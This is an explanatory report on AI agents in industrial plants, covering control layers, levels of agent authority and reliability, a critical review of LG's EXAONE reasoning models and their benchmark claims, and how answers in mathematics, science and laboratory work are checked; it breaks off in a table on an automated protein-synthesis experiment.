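# AI agents in industrial settings: what specialised reasoning models promise and how reliable they are

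## From answering questions to acting: models, agents and industrial plants

An industrial AI agent is a language model connected to the data and software of a factory, refinery or power station so it can look up readings, run calculations and, in some designs, send commands to equipment. In their survey *Industrial Agentic AI*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) judge that industrial applications are still at an early stage and often follow workflows that engineers set in advance. Companies hope agents will do more, partly because the underlying models have become very good at mathematics, science and programming. How much those skills help in a plant depends on how both agents and plants work.

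### Chat models, reasoning models and agents

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text until it can continue almost any text plausibly. A chat model is a language model trained further to answer people. It replies to a question and then does nothing until the person writes again.

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, links the gains of these models to more computation at the moment of use and to training that teaches the model to produce useful steps. One common training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Mathematics and code suit this method well because a program can check millions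 of attempts without human review.

The word "agent" refers to what developers build around a model, and either kind of model can be used in one. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers, defines agents as language models that use tools in a loop, guided by feedback from their environment. It distinguishes them from workflows, in which a programmer's code fixes the order of the steps and the model only carries them out. By that definition, many of the industrial "agents" that Ren and colleagues surveyed are workflows. This can be a sound choice, because a fixed path is easier to test, and Anthropic's engineers advise developers to build the simplest thing that works.

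### One turn of the loop

Suppose that a chemical plant cools a reactor with water from pump A, while pump B stands by as a spare. A low-flow alarm comes on. An alarm of this kind carries little information: it means that a measured value has crossed a threshold. *OperAItor* (2026), a study of agents in a simulated chemical plant, points out that an alarm does not determine the corrective action, and that a single equipment fault can set off several alarms at once. Someone, or something, has to work out what happened. One turn of an agent's loop might go like this:

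1. Observe. The software around the model puts the alarm into the model's input as text, together with recent readings. Flow from pump A has dropped almost to zero, but the reactor temperature has barely moved.
2. Reason. The model writes out possible explanations. The pump may have stopped, a valve may have closed, or the flow sensor may have failed while the water runs as before.
3. Call a tool. The model cannot open a database. It produces a short structured block that names a tool and its inputs, in this case a request for the electric current that pump A's motor drew over the last ten minutes. Ordinary software reads the block and runs the query.
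4. Read the result. The software adds the numbers to the model's input. The motor current fell to zero at the same moment as the flow, so the pump has stopped and the sensor is probably fine.

The next turn starts from this longer text. The agent might query the maintenance records to check whether pump B is fit to run, and then propose starting it. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished, a person steps in, or the agent reaches its turn limit.

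A chat model lacks steps 3 and 4, which matter a great deal here. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixing unit with a main pump and a bypass pump. Switching to the bypass is correct if the main pump has failed, but an over-reaction if only a sensor has failed, because the main route still works. An agent that relies on the alarm alone will sometimes get this wrong, however well it reasons, because the alarm doesn't show whether the pump or the sensor failed.

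Each extra turn can give an agent more facts, but it also adds a chance of error. If each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of 50 steps will be entirely right about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). Real agents do not fit this calculation exactly, because a later reading may expose an earlier mistake, or the agent may build on the mistake for the rest of the task.

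### The layers of a plant

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), published by the US standards agency NIST, starts with the control loop. A sensor measures a quantity such as temperature. A controller compares the measurement with a target, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or motor, then makes the correction. The cycle repeats every few milliseconds in some loops and every few minutes in others.

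The controller is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs a stored control program. A plant's basic process control system consists of the automatic controllers that hold its temperatures, pressures, levels and flows at their set values. The operator watches the process on screens and takes supervisory actions, such as changing a setpoint, starting a standby pump or cutting the feed.

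Plants also have a safety instrumented system, which they usually keep separate from the basic process control system so that a failure there cannot disable it. It has its own sensors, logic and actuators, and its only function is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. Some newer designs let the two systems communicate, but the safety system must still meet the same international standard.

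Every layer has a role when pump A stops. The temperature controller opens the cooling valve wider, but this has no effect because no water is arriving. The alarm alerts the operator, who starts pump B or reduces the feed. If the operator does neither and the temperature reaches its limit, the safety instrumented system shuts the reactor down. This protects people and equipment but interrupts production. The system protects only against dangers that its designers foresaw and set limits for, so an agent could spoil a batch or wear out a pump without crossing any of those limits.

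Language models usually sit high in this structure. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies from several countries, sorts AI uses by the Purdue model, which numbers the levels of a plant from field devices (0) to business networks (5). Predictive machine learning typically runs at levels 0 to 3, while language models typically run at levels 4 and 5 and may use data exported from the plant. A 2026 feature in the trade publication TechTarget similarly reports that agents currently coordinate the work around machines (which technician to send, which part to order) more than they control the machines. Researchers, and vendors such as Schneider Electric, are moving agents closer to the process. Vyas and colleagues place theirs at the operator's level, as a planner that proposes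 supervisory actions and does not change the controllers below it. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025), which reports experiments on laboratory-scale equipment, also recommends that agents begin as advisers above the existing control system.

One reason for keeping language-model agents out of fast control loops is speed. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026), a study of computing tasks for autonomous vehicles, reports timings for 27 calls to a language model. The mean was 3.0 seconds and the 95th percentile was 4.3 seconds. A controller that runs every 10 milliseconds completes 300 cycles in three seconds.

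The other reason is proof. Control engineers can often show mathematically that a conventional loop will settle and not swing out of control. A language model can give different outputs for identical inputs, and it comes with no such guarantee. Du and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Loop*, set out the usual compromise in a formula, which in simplified form reads

u = κ(x; θ)

Here x is the measured state of the plant, u is the command to the actuators, κ is the control rule, and θ is a set of adjustable numbers such as setpoints. The conventional controller recomputes u every few milliseconds. The language model changes only θ, every few seconds or minutes, and if a call to it times out, the controller keeps using the old values. If the model gets θ wrong by δ and the control rule is well behaved, the command is wrong by at most L × |δ|, where L measures how sharply the rule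 responds to its settings. A limited mistake by the model therefore can't cause an unlimited disturbance, and engineers have long experience of designing for disturbances.

This argument holds only if the mistake is limited, so something must reject a setpoint that is 80 degrees too high. Du and Chan call the argument a design template, not a theorem, and name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. They also think the division of labour reflects what engineers can currently prove, not a permanent limit on language models. Faster models would remove the first objection to putting them in the inner loop, but not the second.

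### Four levels of authority

Where an agent sits is one choice, and what it may do there is another. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) includes a scale whose first four levels fit industrial use well. In the case of pump A they look like this:

| Level | What the agent may do | What an error produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observe | Read and log the alarm and the trends | A wrong or missing log entry |
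| Recommend | Advise the operator to start pump B | Bad advice, which the operator can reject |
| Act after approval | Send the start command once the operator agrees | A wrong action, if the operator misses the error |
| Act within limits | Start pump B on its own when preset conditions hold | A wrong action that nobody reviewed |

Each increase in autonomy removes a safeguard between an error and the equipment. When the agent only recommends, a person who knows the plant can still reject a bad recommendation, although it can also lead that person to drop a better idea. When the agent needs approval to act, safety depends on how carefully the operator reads the request. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, list disengaged users and meaningless approvals as an open problem. An operator who has approved two hundred sensible commands may not check the next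 one carefully. When the agent acts on its own within set limits, safety depends on whoever wrote the limits. If they forgot that pump B might be in pieces for maintenance, no one is there to catch the mistake before the agent acts.

Physical actions make this worse because many of them cannot be undone. A programmer can restore yesterday's version of a file, but an operator who returns a setpoint to its old value cannot reverse the chemical reactions that happened in the meantime or the damage to the seals of a pump that ran dry. *Separating Capability from Permission*, by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at the oil company ExxonMobil (2026), likewise classifies an agent's changes to a code repository as reversible and its control commands to a chemical process as irreversible.

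ExxonMobil's engineers set an agent's authority mainly by the consequences of an error, and only secondarily by what the agent can do. They describe two of the company's own agents. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. Its designers judged it able to pursue open-ended goals without step-by-step supervision, but a bad repair can corrupt other data, so a person monitors it and approves consequential actions. The other helps engineers who must review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks as well as advise, but the company restricts it to advice because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and a wrongly sized piece of equipment cannot be corrected once it is down the well. In both agents, each component reasons in short chains, typically three or four steps in the data agent, because the designers do not trust language models over longer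 ones.

### Capability and reliability

An agent is capable if it can do a task. It is reliable if it does the task consistently, even when someone words the request differently or a data source fails to respond, and if its failures are foreseeable and limited. An average score doesn't distinguish between the two. For example, two agents might each succeed on 90% of pump alarms. If the first always fails on alarms from one old type of pump, the plant can route those alarms to a person. But if the second fails on a random 10%, the plant has to check its work on every alarm.

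Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They found that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability, and that agents able to solve a task often failed to do so consistently. Their tests involved web research and customer service, so the detailed results may not apply to industrial plants. They conclude that an agent that fails unpredictably one time in ten can be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system, and this seems to apply to plants too. Reliability matters more relative to capability as an agent's level of authority increases.

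There are decent reasons to expect reasoning models to do well in industrial plants. Tracing an alarm to its cause resembles solving a physics problem or finding a software bug, and a model that has learned to test competing hypotheses should be able to do the same with a faulty pump. But models learned this skill on problems whose answers could be checked. Anthropic's engineers attribute the success of coding agents partly to automated tests, which verify the code and let the agent try again after a failure. An operator facing a stopped pump has no such tests. Some readings are missing or wrong, nobody knows the right answer in advance, and a second attempt may not be possible. Simulations can provide some of the missing checks, to the extent that they match the real plant.

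The question in every case is whether a model that is good at solving problems with checkable answers can also act reliably when the data are incomplete and nobody knows the answer. EXAONE Deep, a reasoning model built by an industrial group, is an example of such a model before anyone connects it to a plant.

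## EXAONE Deep: a reasoning model built by an industrial group

LG Group is a South Korean conglomerate whose companies make home appliances, chemicals and batteries. Its AI laboratory, LG AI Research, released the EXAONE Deep family of reasoning models in March 2025. The announcement, *EXAONE Deep Released*, opens by describing an approaching "era of Agentic AI" in which AI forms hypotheses, tests them and makes decisions without human instructions. It calls better reasoning models essential to reaching that era. KED Global's *LG takes on Big Tech AI in reasoning with Exaone Deep* (2025) repeated the promise to business readers almost word for word.

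EXAONE Deep comes in three sizes, with 2.4, 7.8 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). All three are open-weight, so researchers can download the parameters and run the models on their own machines. This appeals to companies that do not want process data to leave the site, although the licence limits what they may do with the models.

### How LG trained the models

LG's researchers started from EXAONE 3.5 Instruct, a set of chat models they had released in December 2024. They trained these models further in three stages, described in the technical paper *EXAONE Deep* (2025).

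The largest stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples. LG used 1.6 million of them, each with a question, a long line of thought and a short final answer. One question is about the sum of three complex numbers, given their pairwise products. The line of thought starts with the idea of multiplying all three equations together, raises the concern that the square root will be ambiguous, and then switches to solving for one number at a time. LG included this hesitation so that the model would learn to check and correct itself as well as calculate. The examples contain about 12 billion tokens (word fragments), an average of 7,500 per example, and cover mathematics, code, science and a mixed category. KED Global reported that LG also uses domain data from its affiliates, but the paper has no separate category for industrial problems.

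LG then trained the model on 20,000 items of preference data, each typically a question with a better and a worse answer. It used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the model to make the better answer more probable and the worse one less so. This can teach qualities that a program can't easily check, such as clarity.

The last stage was reinforcement learning on 10,000 items. LG used a variant of a method called GRPO, in which the model answers the same question several times and the training compares the answers with one another. *EXAONE 4.0* (2025), LG's paper on the next model, gives the arithmetic for a later version. If answer i earns reward r_i, its advantage within the group is

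A_i = r_i − (average reward of the other answers)

Suppose the model answers a problem four times and only one answer is right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The right answer has an advantage of 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong answer has an advantage of 0 − 1/3 ≈ −0.33. Training then makes the right answer's chain of steps more likely and the others less likely. If all four answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them, so LG removed the easiest problems from the 4.0 training set beforehand. The rewards came mostly from programs, which checked that mathematics answers matched the known ones and that code passed every test. If a science answer failed the program's comparison, another language model checked it.

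Fine-tuning EXAONE Deep took far less compute than the original training. LG counts 1.25 × 10^24 arithmetic operations for pretraining the 32B model and 7.04 × 10^21 for fine-tuning it, or 0.56% as much. By the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, the fine-tuning figure equals about three passes through the 12 billion tokens of worked examples, leaving almost nothing for the other two stages (unless LG left them out of the count). The same is true of both smaller models. EXAONE Deep therefore probably learned to reason mostly by imitation. A company with a decent chat model could also add long reasoning with fairly little compute, provided it had the worked examples. EXAONE Deep used 1.6 million of them, and that many would probably be hard to obtain for faults in a chemical plant.

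### The scores of March 2025

LG compared the 32B model with several others, including DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, about 21 times as many.

| Benchmark | What it asks | EXAONE Deep 32B | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 500 competition mathematics problems | 95.7 | 97.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 harder problems from a US contest | 72.1 | 79.8 |
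| AIME 2025 | The next year's 30 problems | 65.8 | 66.8 |
| CSAT 2025 | Mathematics section of Korea's university entrance exam | 94.5 | 89.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level multiple choice in physics, chemistry and biology | 66.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems; the code must pass tests | 59.5 | 65.9 |
| MMLU | Multiple choice across many school and professional subjects | 83.0 | 90.8 |
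| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU | 74.0 | 84.0 |

EXAONE Deep leads on one of the eight rows, the Korean exam, where LG tested both models itself and left out the diagrams. It comes close on most of the others, which was a good result for its size in early 2025. The widest gap, ten points, is on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on breadth of knowledge, and a small model can store fewer facts. In a plant, that gap may matter more than a few points on competition mathematics.

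These scores are now out of date. *EXAONE 4.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes an LG model of almost the same size, reports a score of 92.6 on AIME 2026.

### Two scores for one exam

LG's announcement gives a score of 90.0 on AIME 2024, rather than 72.1, and calls it the highest performance among competing models. Both scores are correct, but only 90.0 comes from a majority vote, which the announcement's text doesn't explain.

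LG's researchers had the model answer each of the 30 questions 64 times, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the answers could differ. For one question,

pass@1 = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_k) / k

where k is the number of answers and p_i is 1 if answer i is right and 0 if it is wrong. A question that the model gets right in 16 of 64 attempts contributes 0.25. The average over all questions estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. For the majority vote, or cons@64, only the most frequent of the 64 answers counts, so each question contributes either 1 or 0.

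Voting helps when a model's wrong answers are spread over many values, as they can be on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Suppose a model gets a question right 40% of the time and gives no single wrong number more than 5% of the time. Among 64 answers, the right number appears about 26 times and the most common wrong number typically only a handful of times. The vote is almost certainly right, so a question that scores 0.4 in pass@1 scores 1 in the vote. But if the model gives one particular wrong number 50% of the time, that number leads by about 32 to 26 and wins the vote roughly four times in five.

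Industrial faults can easily lead many chains of reasoning to the same wrong answer. If a flow sensor has failed, all 64 chains start from the same false reading, and many of them may wrongly identify the pump as the cause. Voting also requires answers that a program can match, such as whole numbers or perhaps a choice between two pumps, but two written repair plans will rarely be identical. Voting also takes about 64 times the computation of a single answer.

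The two scores together also show how often single answers were wrong on questions that the vote got right. A score of 90.0 means that the vote got 27 of 30 questions right. Single answers were right 72.1% of the time, which is equivalent to 21.6 questions. Even if every correct single answer came from those 27 questions, the model answered them correctly in at most 21.6 / 27 = 80% of its attempts, so at least one in five single answers to them was wrong. An agent that acts on its first answer would score 72.1%, and its pass^k, which requires success in every one of k attempts, would be lower still.

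The ranking also depends on the measure. By majority vote, EXAONE Deep scores 90.0, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which both score 86.7. QwQ-32B is the same size as EXAONE Deep. When single answers are scored, EXAONE Deep ranks fourth of the five models in LG's comparison, behind DeepSeek-R1 (79.8), QwQ-32B (79.5) and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 (72.6).

Even the winning margin, 90.0 to 86.7, is only one question. If the 30 questions are a random sample of those the contest might set, the standard error of a score p is √(p(1 − p)/30). For p = 0.9 that is 0.055, so the 95% margin is about 11 points either way. (This formula is crude so close to 100%; Wilson's method, which suits small samples better, gives a range from 74% to 97%.) For the pass@1 score, averaging over 64 attempts removes most of the luck in the model's answers but none of the luck in the choice of questions,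 so the margin for 72.1 could be as wide as 16 points either way. Comparisons between models are somewhat tighter, since they all faced the same questions. Still, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 79.8 on the 2024 exam to 66.8 on the 2025 exam with no change to its size or purpose. Part of that fall may come from older questions leaking into training data, which is common as benchmarks age.

### The limits in LG's own paper

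The technical paper claims much less than the announcement. In it, LG's researchers "strongly recommend" EXAONE 3.5 Instruct, the ordinary chat models they started from, for a wider range of real-world uses. They write that EXAONE Deep mainly solves problems in fields with clear answers, and that they hope to extend it later to questions whose answers are less clear or still unknown. Most work in a plant's control room involves questions of the second kind. The licence allows only research and forbids commercial use of the models and their output, so a plant would have needed a separate agreement to use them in its operations.

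*EXAONE 4.0* helps to explain the recommendation. LG's researchers found that the new model got worse at other kinds of task after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, so they added more preference training to correct this. Their comparison of small models also marks the tool-use scores of EXAONE Deep 2.4B as not applicable, a label they use when a model does not support a task or its input length. EXAONE Deep was good at solving problems, but LG presented it as a step towards agents before testing it as an agent. None of the eight benchmarks from March 2025 involved a tool, a second turn or a faulty sensor.

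### Adding tools

LG released EXAONE 4.0 in July 2025 to try to supply what was missing. The model combines a quick mode and a reasoning mode. LG also trained it on long conversations in which an agent calls tools, reads the results and talks with a user until the task is finished. According to LG AI Research's *Unveiling EXAONE 4.0, the next generation of hybrid AI*, the model also supports the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software.

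K-EXAONE followed in January 2026. It has 236 billion parameters, of which it uses about 23 billion at a time, and LG built it for a government programme to give South Korea its own large models. *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) describes how LG avoided the cost of building real tool environments by using language models to generate practice environments with tasks and pass criteria. LG then tested models in these environments and removed the unrealistic and unsolvable cases, which left hundreds of tasks.

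Both models can answer with or without long reasoning, so LG's results give a rough idea of what reasoning adds to different kinds of work:

| Model and test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EXAONE 4.0, AIME 2025 | 35.9 | 85.3 | +49.4 |
| EXAONE 4.0, BFCL-v3 (calling the right function) | 65.2 | 63.9 | −1.3 |
| EXAONE 4.0, Tau-Bench retail | 55.9 | 62.8 | +6.9 |
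| EXAONE 4.0, Tau-Bench airline | 25.5 | 51.5 | +26.0 |
| K-EXAONE, AIME 2025 | 44.6 | 92.8 | +48.2 |
| K-EXAONE, τ²-Bench retail | 73.2 | 78.6 | +5.4 |
| K-EXAONE, τ²-Bench airline | 42.6 | 60.4 | +17.8 |
| K-EXAONE, τ²-Bench telecom | 44.0 | 73.5 | +29.5 |

In Tau-Bench and its successor τ²-Bench, the agent serves a simulated customer, looks things up with tools and must follow company rules. Reasoning helps with these tasks, sometimes a lot, but less than with mathematics, and it doesn't improve the simpler skill of calling the right function. The comparison is imperfect because the reasoning and non-reasoning modes were trained on different data.

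The telecom tasks are probably the closest of these to industrial work, since the agent has to find out why a customer's phone service has stopped working. With reasoning on, EXAONE 4.0 scored only 23.7 on them, while K-EXAONE scored 73.5. EXAONE 4.0 already scored 85.3 on the AIME 2025 mathematics test, against K-EXAONE's 92.8, so its poor troubleshooting wasn't mainly due to weak mathematics. K-EXAONE was larger and also had more practice using tools, and these scores can't show how much each difference contributed.

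Models with nearly equal mathematics scores can differ widely in how well they repair software. In LG's comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2 (93.1), K-EXAONE (92.8), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (92.5) and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model (92.3) scored within a point of each other on the mathematics benchmark AIME 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on real bugs in software projects, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 73.1, gpt-oss-120b 62.4, K-EXAONE 49.4 and the Qwen3 model 25.0. LG used its rivals' published figures where they existed, so some of the spread may come from differences in the software around the models, but a 48-point gap is hard to explain that way. A buyer who compared only the mathematics scores would have learned almost nothing about this gap.

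Reasoning also takes time. LG's researchers capped the length of EXAONE 4.0's reasoning and forced an answer whenever it reached the cap. With up to 64,000 tokens, the 32B model scored 85.3 on AIME 2025. It scored 74.8 with 32,000 tokens and 44.2 with 16,000, the latter not far above its score without long reasoning. An agent that needs tens of thousands of tokens to work out why a pump has stopped may finish too late to prevent a reactor trip.

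### Industrial documents

EXAONE 4.5, released in April 2026, added vision to the 32B model. LG aimed it at industrial paperwork, including contracts, technical drawings, financial statements and scanned documents, according to Digital Today. LG AI Research's *LG's first publicly released Vision Language Model, EXAONE 4.5* describes special training data for industrial documents with complex tables, formulas and several columns of text. The technical report suggests further uses, such as spotting defects on an assembly line or checking pipeline diagrams against manuals, but gives no results for them.

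LG tested EXAONE 4.5 on five public benchmarks of document understanding. It scored 89.0 on AI2D (science diagrams), 62.2 on ChartQAPro and 71.7 on CharXiv (both charts), 63.2 on OCRBench v2 (reading text in images) and 81.2 on OmniDocBench (turning whole pages into structured text). These skills would be useful to a maintenance engineer, but none of the benchmarks consists of piping diagrams or pump manuals. In LG's own report, Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model from Alibaba, scored higher on all five, which contradicts LG's claim in the abstract that EXAONE 4.5 beats the best models of similar size at document understanding.

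### The K-EXAONE models of 2026

LG released K-EXAONE 2.0 on 31 July 2026, with 750 billion parameters and a licence that allows commercial use. According to LG AI Research's information page for the model, *K-EXAONE-2.0-750B-A37B*, it scored 68.2 on SWE-bench Verified, up from 49.4 for the first K-EXAONE, but the same 14.2 on τ³-Banking, a set of customer-service tasks at a simulated bank. In its announcement, LG AI Research presented the 14.2 as a win over two Chinese models, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5, but left out that DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 25.8 and that LG's own model had not improved. The test is hard for other models too. The best of eight models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on another open model, scored 37.3.

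The newest release is K-EXAONE 2.5, which LG opened to outside developers free of charge on 9 November 2026. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026) reports LG's own test results, including a score of 74.6 on AutomationBench. This benchmark measures the automation of office tasks with online business software, not factory work. K-EXAONE 2.0 had scored 16.9 on it, according to the Korean news report *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중* by 이 (Lee, 2026). Lee adds that K-EXAONE 2.5 trails the Chinese model GLM-5.3 on three of the four agent tests that LG published, and that LG compared it with a lighter DeepSeek model rather than the strongest one.

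LG's AutomationBench score rose from 16.9 to 74.6 in eight weeks, a jump large enough to need checking. *K2-Horizon* reports scores between 8.0 and 34.7 on the public version of the benchmark for eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6. The newest models may have improved very quickly, or LG may have used a different version or scoring rule. LG also told The Korea Times that overall performance across 24 benchmarks had risen by more than 70% since July. The July average across 24 benchmarks was 70.1, and a 70% rise would bring it to 119, above the maximum of 100, so LG must have used other tests or another way of averaging. It may have averaged the percentage gains, in which case AutomationBench's 341% gain alone would account for 14 of the 70 points. On Claw-Eval, a test of workplace problem-solving, the published score fell from 77.7 to 77.3.

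Lee reports that in the summer review of the South Korean government's model programme, LG's entry ranked first with experts and the public but last of four on benchmarks. LG plans to finish its next model by January 2027, before the final review in February.

### LG's own factories and laboratories

LG has an advantage over most AI developers because it owns plants where it can try its models. In October 2025 about 60,000 employees, three-quarters of the group, had ChatEXAONE, an assistant for translating email and summarising documents, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Research Chief* (2025). The same article reports that LG Chem uses EXAONE in petrochemical production but gives no measured result.

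The manufacturing figure that LG has published is for EXAONE Tabular, a different kind of model, which predicts values from tables of numbers such as sensor readings from a production line. In *LG AI Research seeks to address industrial challenges with 'expert' AI models*, Nam (2026) reports LG's claim that it cuts the time needed to respond to "model changes" in manufacturing by 85%. Nam describes it as based on the EXAONE language model, but in LG's own account, *Rediscovering the Value of Field Data*, Eo (2026) says that the company trained it from scratch on artificial tables. It has about 21 million parameters, compared with 32 billion for EXAONE Deep 32B. Given a table of past cases with known outcomes, it predicts the outcomes of new ones without further training. Eo writes that LG already uses it to detect defects in battery cells, and reports strong results on public benchmarks,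 but gives no rates of missed defects or false alarms from the factory. A predictor like this can warn that a cell is likely to fail, but it offers little evidence about agents because it does not choose tools or actions.

The most striking laboratory result comes from EXAONE Discovery, a model for scientific work. Nam reports that it screened 420,000 candidate substances for LG Household & Health Care in one day and picked out ramsidil, which may help to prevent hair loss. LG compares that day with the 22 months such a discovery usually takes. The comparison overstates the time saved if the 22 months include laboratory tests, because screening only chooses what to test. Even so, screening is a good use of a fallible model, because a bad candidate wastes some laboratory time but the experiment reveals the error. As of September 2026, LG was still planning an autonomous laboratory in which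 a model would predict the result of synthesising a new material, robots would run the experiment and the model would use the results to plan the next one.

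## How answers in mathematics, science and coding are checked

The checks in mathematics, science and coding determine whether a model's answer counts as right, as the laboratory tests do in LG's hair-loss screening. A faulty check makes the resulting score unreliable, and auditors have found serious faults in several of the best-known checks.

### Mathematics: from final answers to complete proofs

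The easiest way to check an answer in mathematics is to have a program compare a model's final answer with the known one, as with AIME and similar exams. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so a model whose two mistakes cancel out gets full marks. These exams have also become too easy for strong models. Buntz (2025), in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, lists a score of 100% for GPT-5.2 on AIME 2025, nine months after LG reported 65.8 for EXAONE Deep. FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems from the research group Epoch AI, became too easy only a little later. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on its hardest tier in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, and by June Claude Fable 5 scored 88%. The Next Web (2026) gives 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra in September.

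A proof has no final number to compare. Mathematicians increasingly check proofs with Lean, a programming language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s to verify software. They write a statement and every step of its proof in Lean, and a small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. If any step does not, the kernel rejects the proof. The test is the same whoever wrote the steps, so an AI can try any number of bad ideas without weakening the proof that finally passes. The kernel itself could have a bug, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in all of them.

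An AI proof from November 2026 shows which part of the checking is left to people. It concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a matrix, a square grid of numbers. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d),

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a 13 × 13 matrix, the determinant and the permanent are each a sum of more than six billion products. The standard elimination method finds the determinant with fewer than a thousand multiplications and divisions. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, meaning that for any fixed power k, n^k additions and multiplications are too few for some matrix sizes n. This conjecture is known as VP ≠ VNP.

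Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November, both with Lean versions. Anthropic's paper, by an internal Claude model, is about 70 pages long and comes with about 73,000 lines of Lean, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*. The Lean proof passed three independently written checkers.

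These checkers guarantee that the conclusion follows from the definitions in the Lean files. They don't check whether those definitions match what mathematicians mean. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that Anthropic draws the same distinction in its documentation. If, for example, the files allowed a calculation to use each intermediate result only once, the theorem would rule out far fewer shortcuts, because real calculations can reuse results. Lean would still accept the proof. Someone who knows the field therefore has to read the definitions and the final statement, but not the 73,000 lines. This can save a great deal of work. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release in which a reader has twelve formal statements to check instead of 249 pages.

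The wording of a statement also matters in practice. OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and later published it with a Lean version. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reported that the published result was narrower than the announcement. Lean could not have caught this, because it checks the proof files and not what a company tells the press about them.

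### Science: answer keys and their errors

Most science benchmarks rely on an answer key. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, each question has four lettered options, and a program checks whether the model chose the correct one. Guessing would score about 25%. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.0%, according to Tabbit's summary of OpenAI's figures. At scores this high, a few errors in the key could matter as much as real differences between models.

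*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) was designed to be harder than older tests such as MMLU, on which models already scored above 90%. Subject experts around the world contributed its 2,500 questions, all multiple-choice or short-answer so that a program could grade them. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, then checked 321 of the chemistry and biology questions with one of its agents and a group of independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% or so depended on interpretation. A later check by the exam's own team found an error rate of 18%.

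Ríos attributes the errors to the makers' preference for questions that leading models got wrong. Such a filter increases the share of faulty questions. For example, if 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer key and models can answer 80% of the sound ones, 190 of the 950 sound questions survive the filter. Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones also survive, because a correct answer doesn't match the key. The finished exam then has about 50 faulty questions out of 240, or roughly 20%, up from 5% of submissions.

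A model that answers such a question correctly loses a point. If the two audits are roughly right about chemistry and biology, a flawless expert would score only about 70% to 80% on that part of the exam, and a model's score far above that would be suspicious. R&D World (2026) lists a score of 59.0% for Claude Mythos 5 on the whole exam without tools.

### An experiment as the check

Researchers can check a model's proposals by laboratory measurement, without an answer key. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston to look for a cheaper way of making protein. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) contrasts biology with mathematics and physics, where researchers can often test ideas without physical experiments. The project used cell-free protein synthesis, which makes protein with the contents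 of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. Its cost depends on many ingredients, including DNA, cell extract, salts and energy sources.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 proposed mixtures for a plastic plate with 384 small wells. A validation program rejected any plan with an impossible volume or a missing control. Robots then mixed reactions of 20 microlitres each, and an instrument measured how strongly the product, a green fluorescent protein, glowed. GPT-5 received the results and designed the next batch. Each plate held four copies of each of 78 mixtures, plus samples with a known amount of protein and positive and negative controls. The copies showed how much results varied by chance, and the controls helped show when a whole plate had gone wrong.

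| Step | Plates | Different mixtures | What was new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
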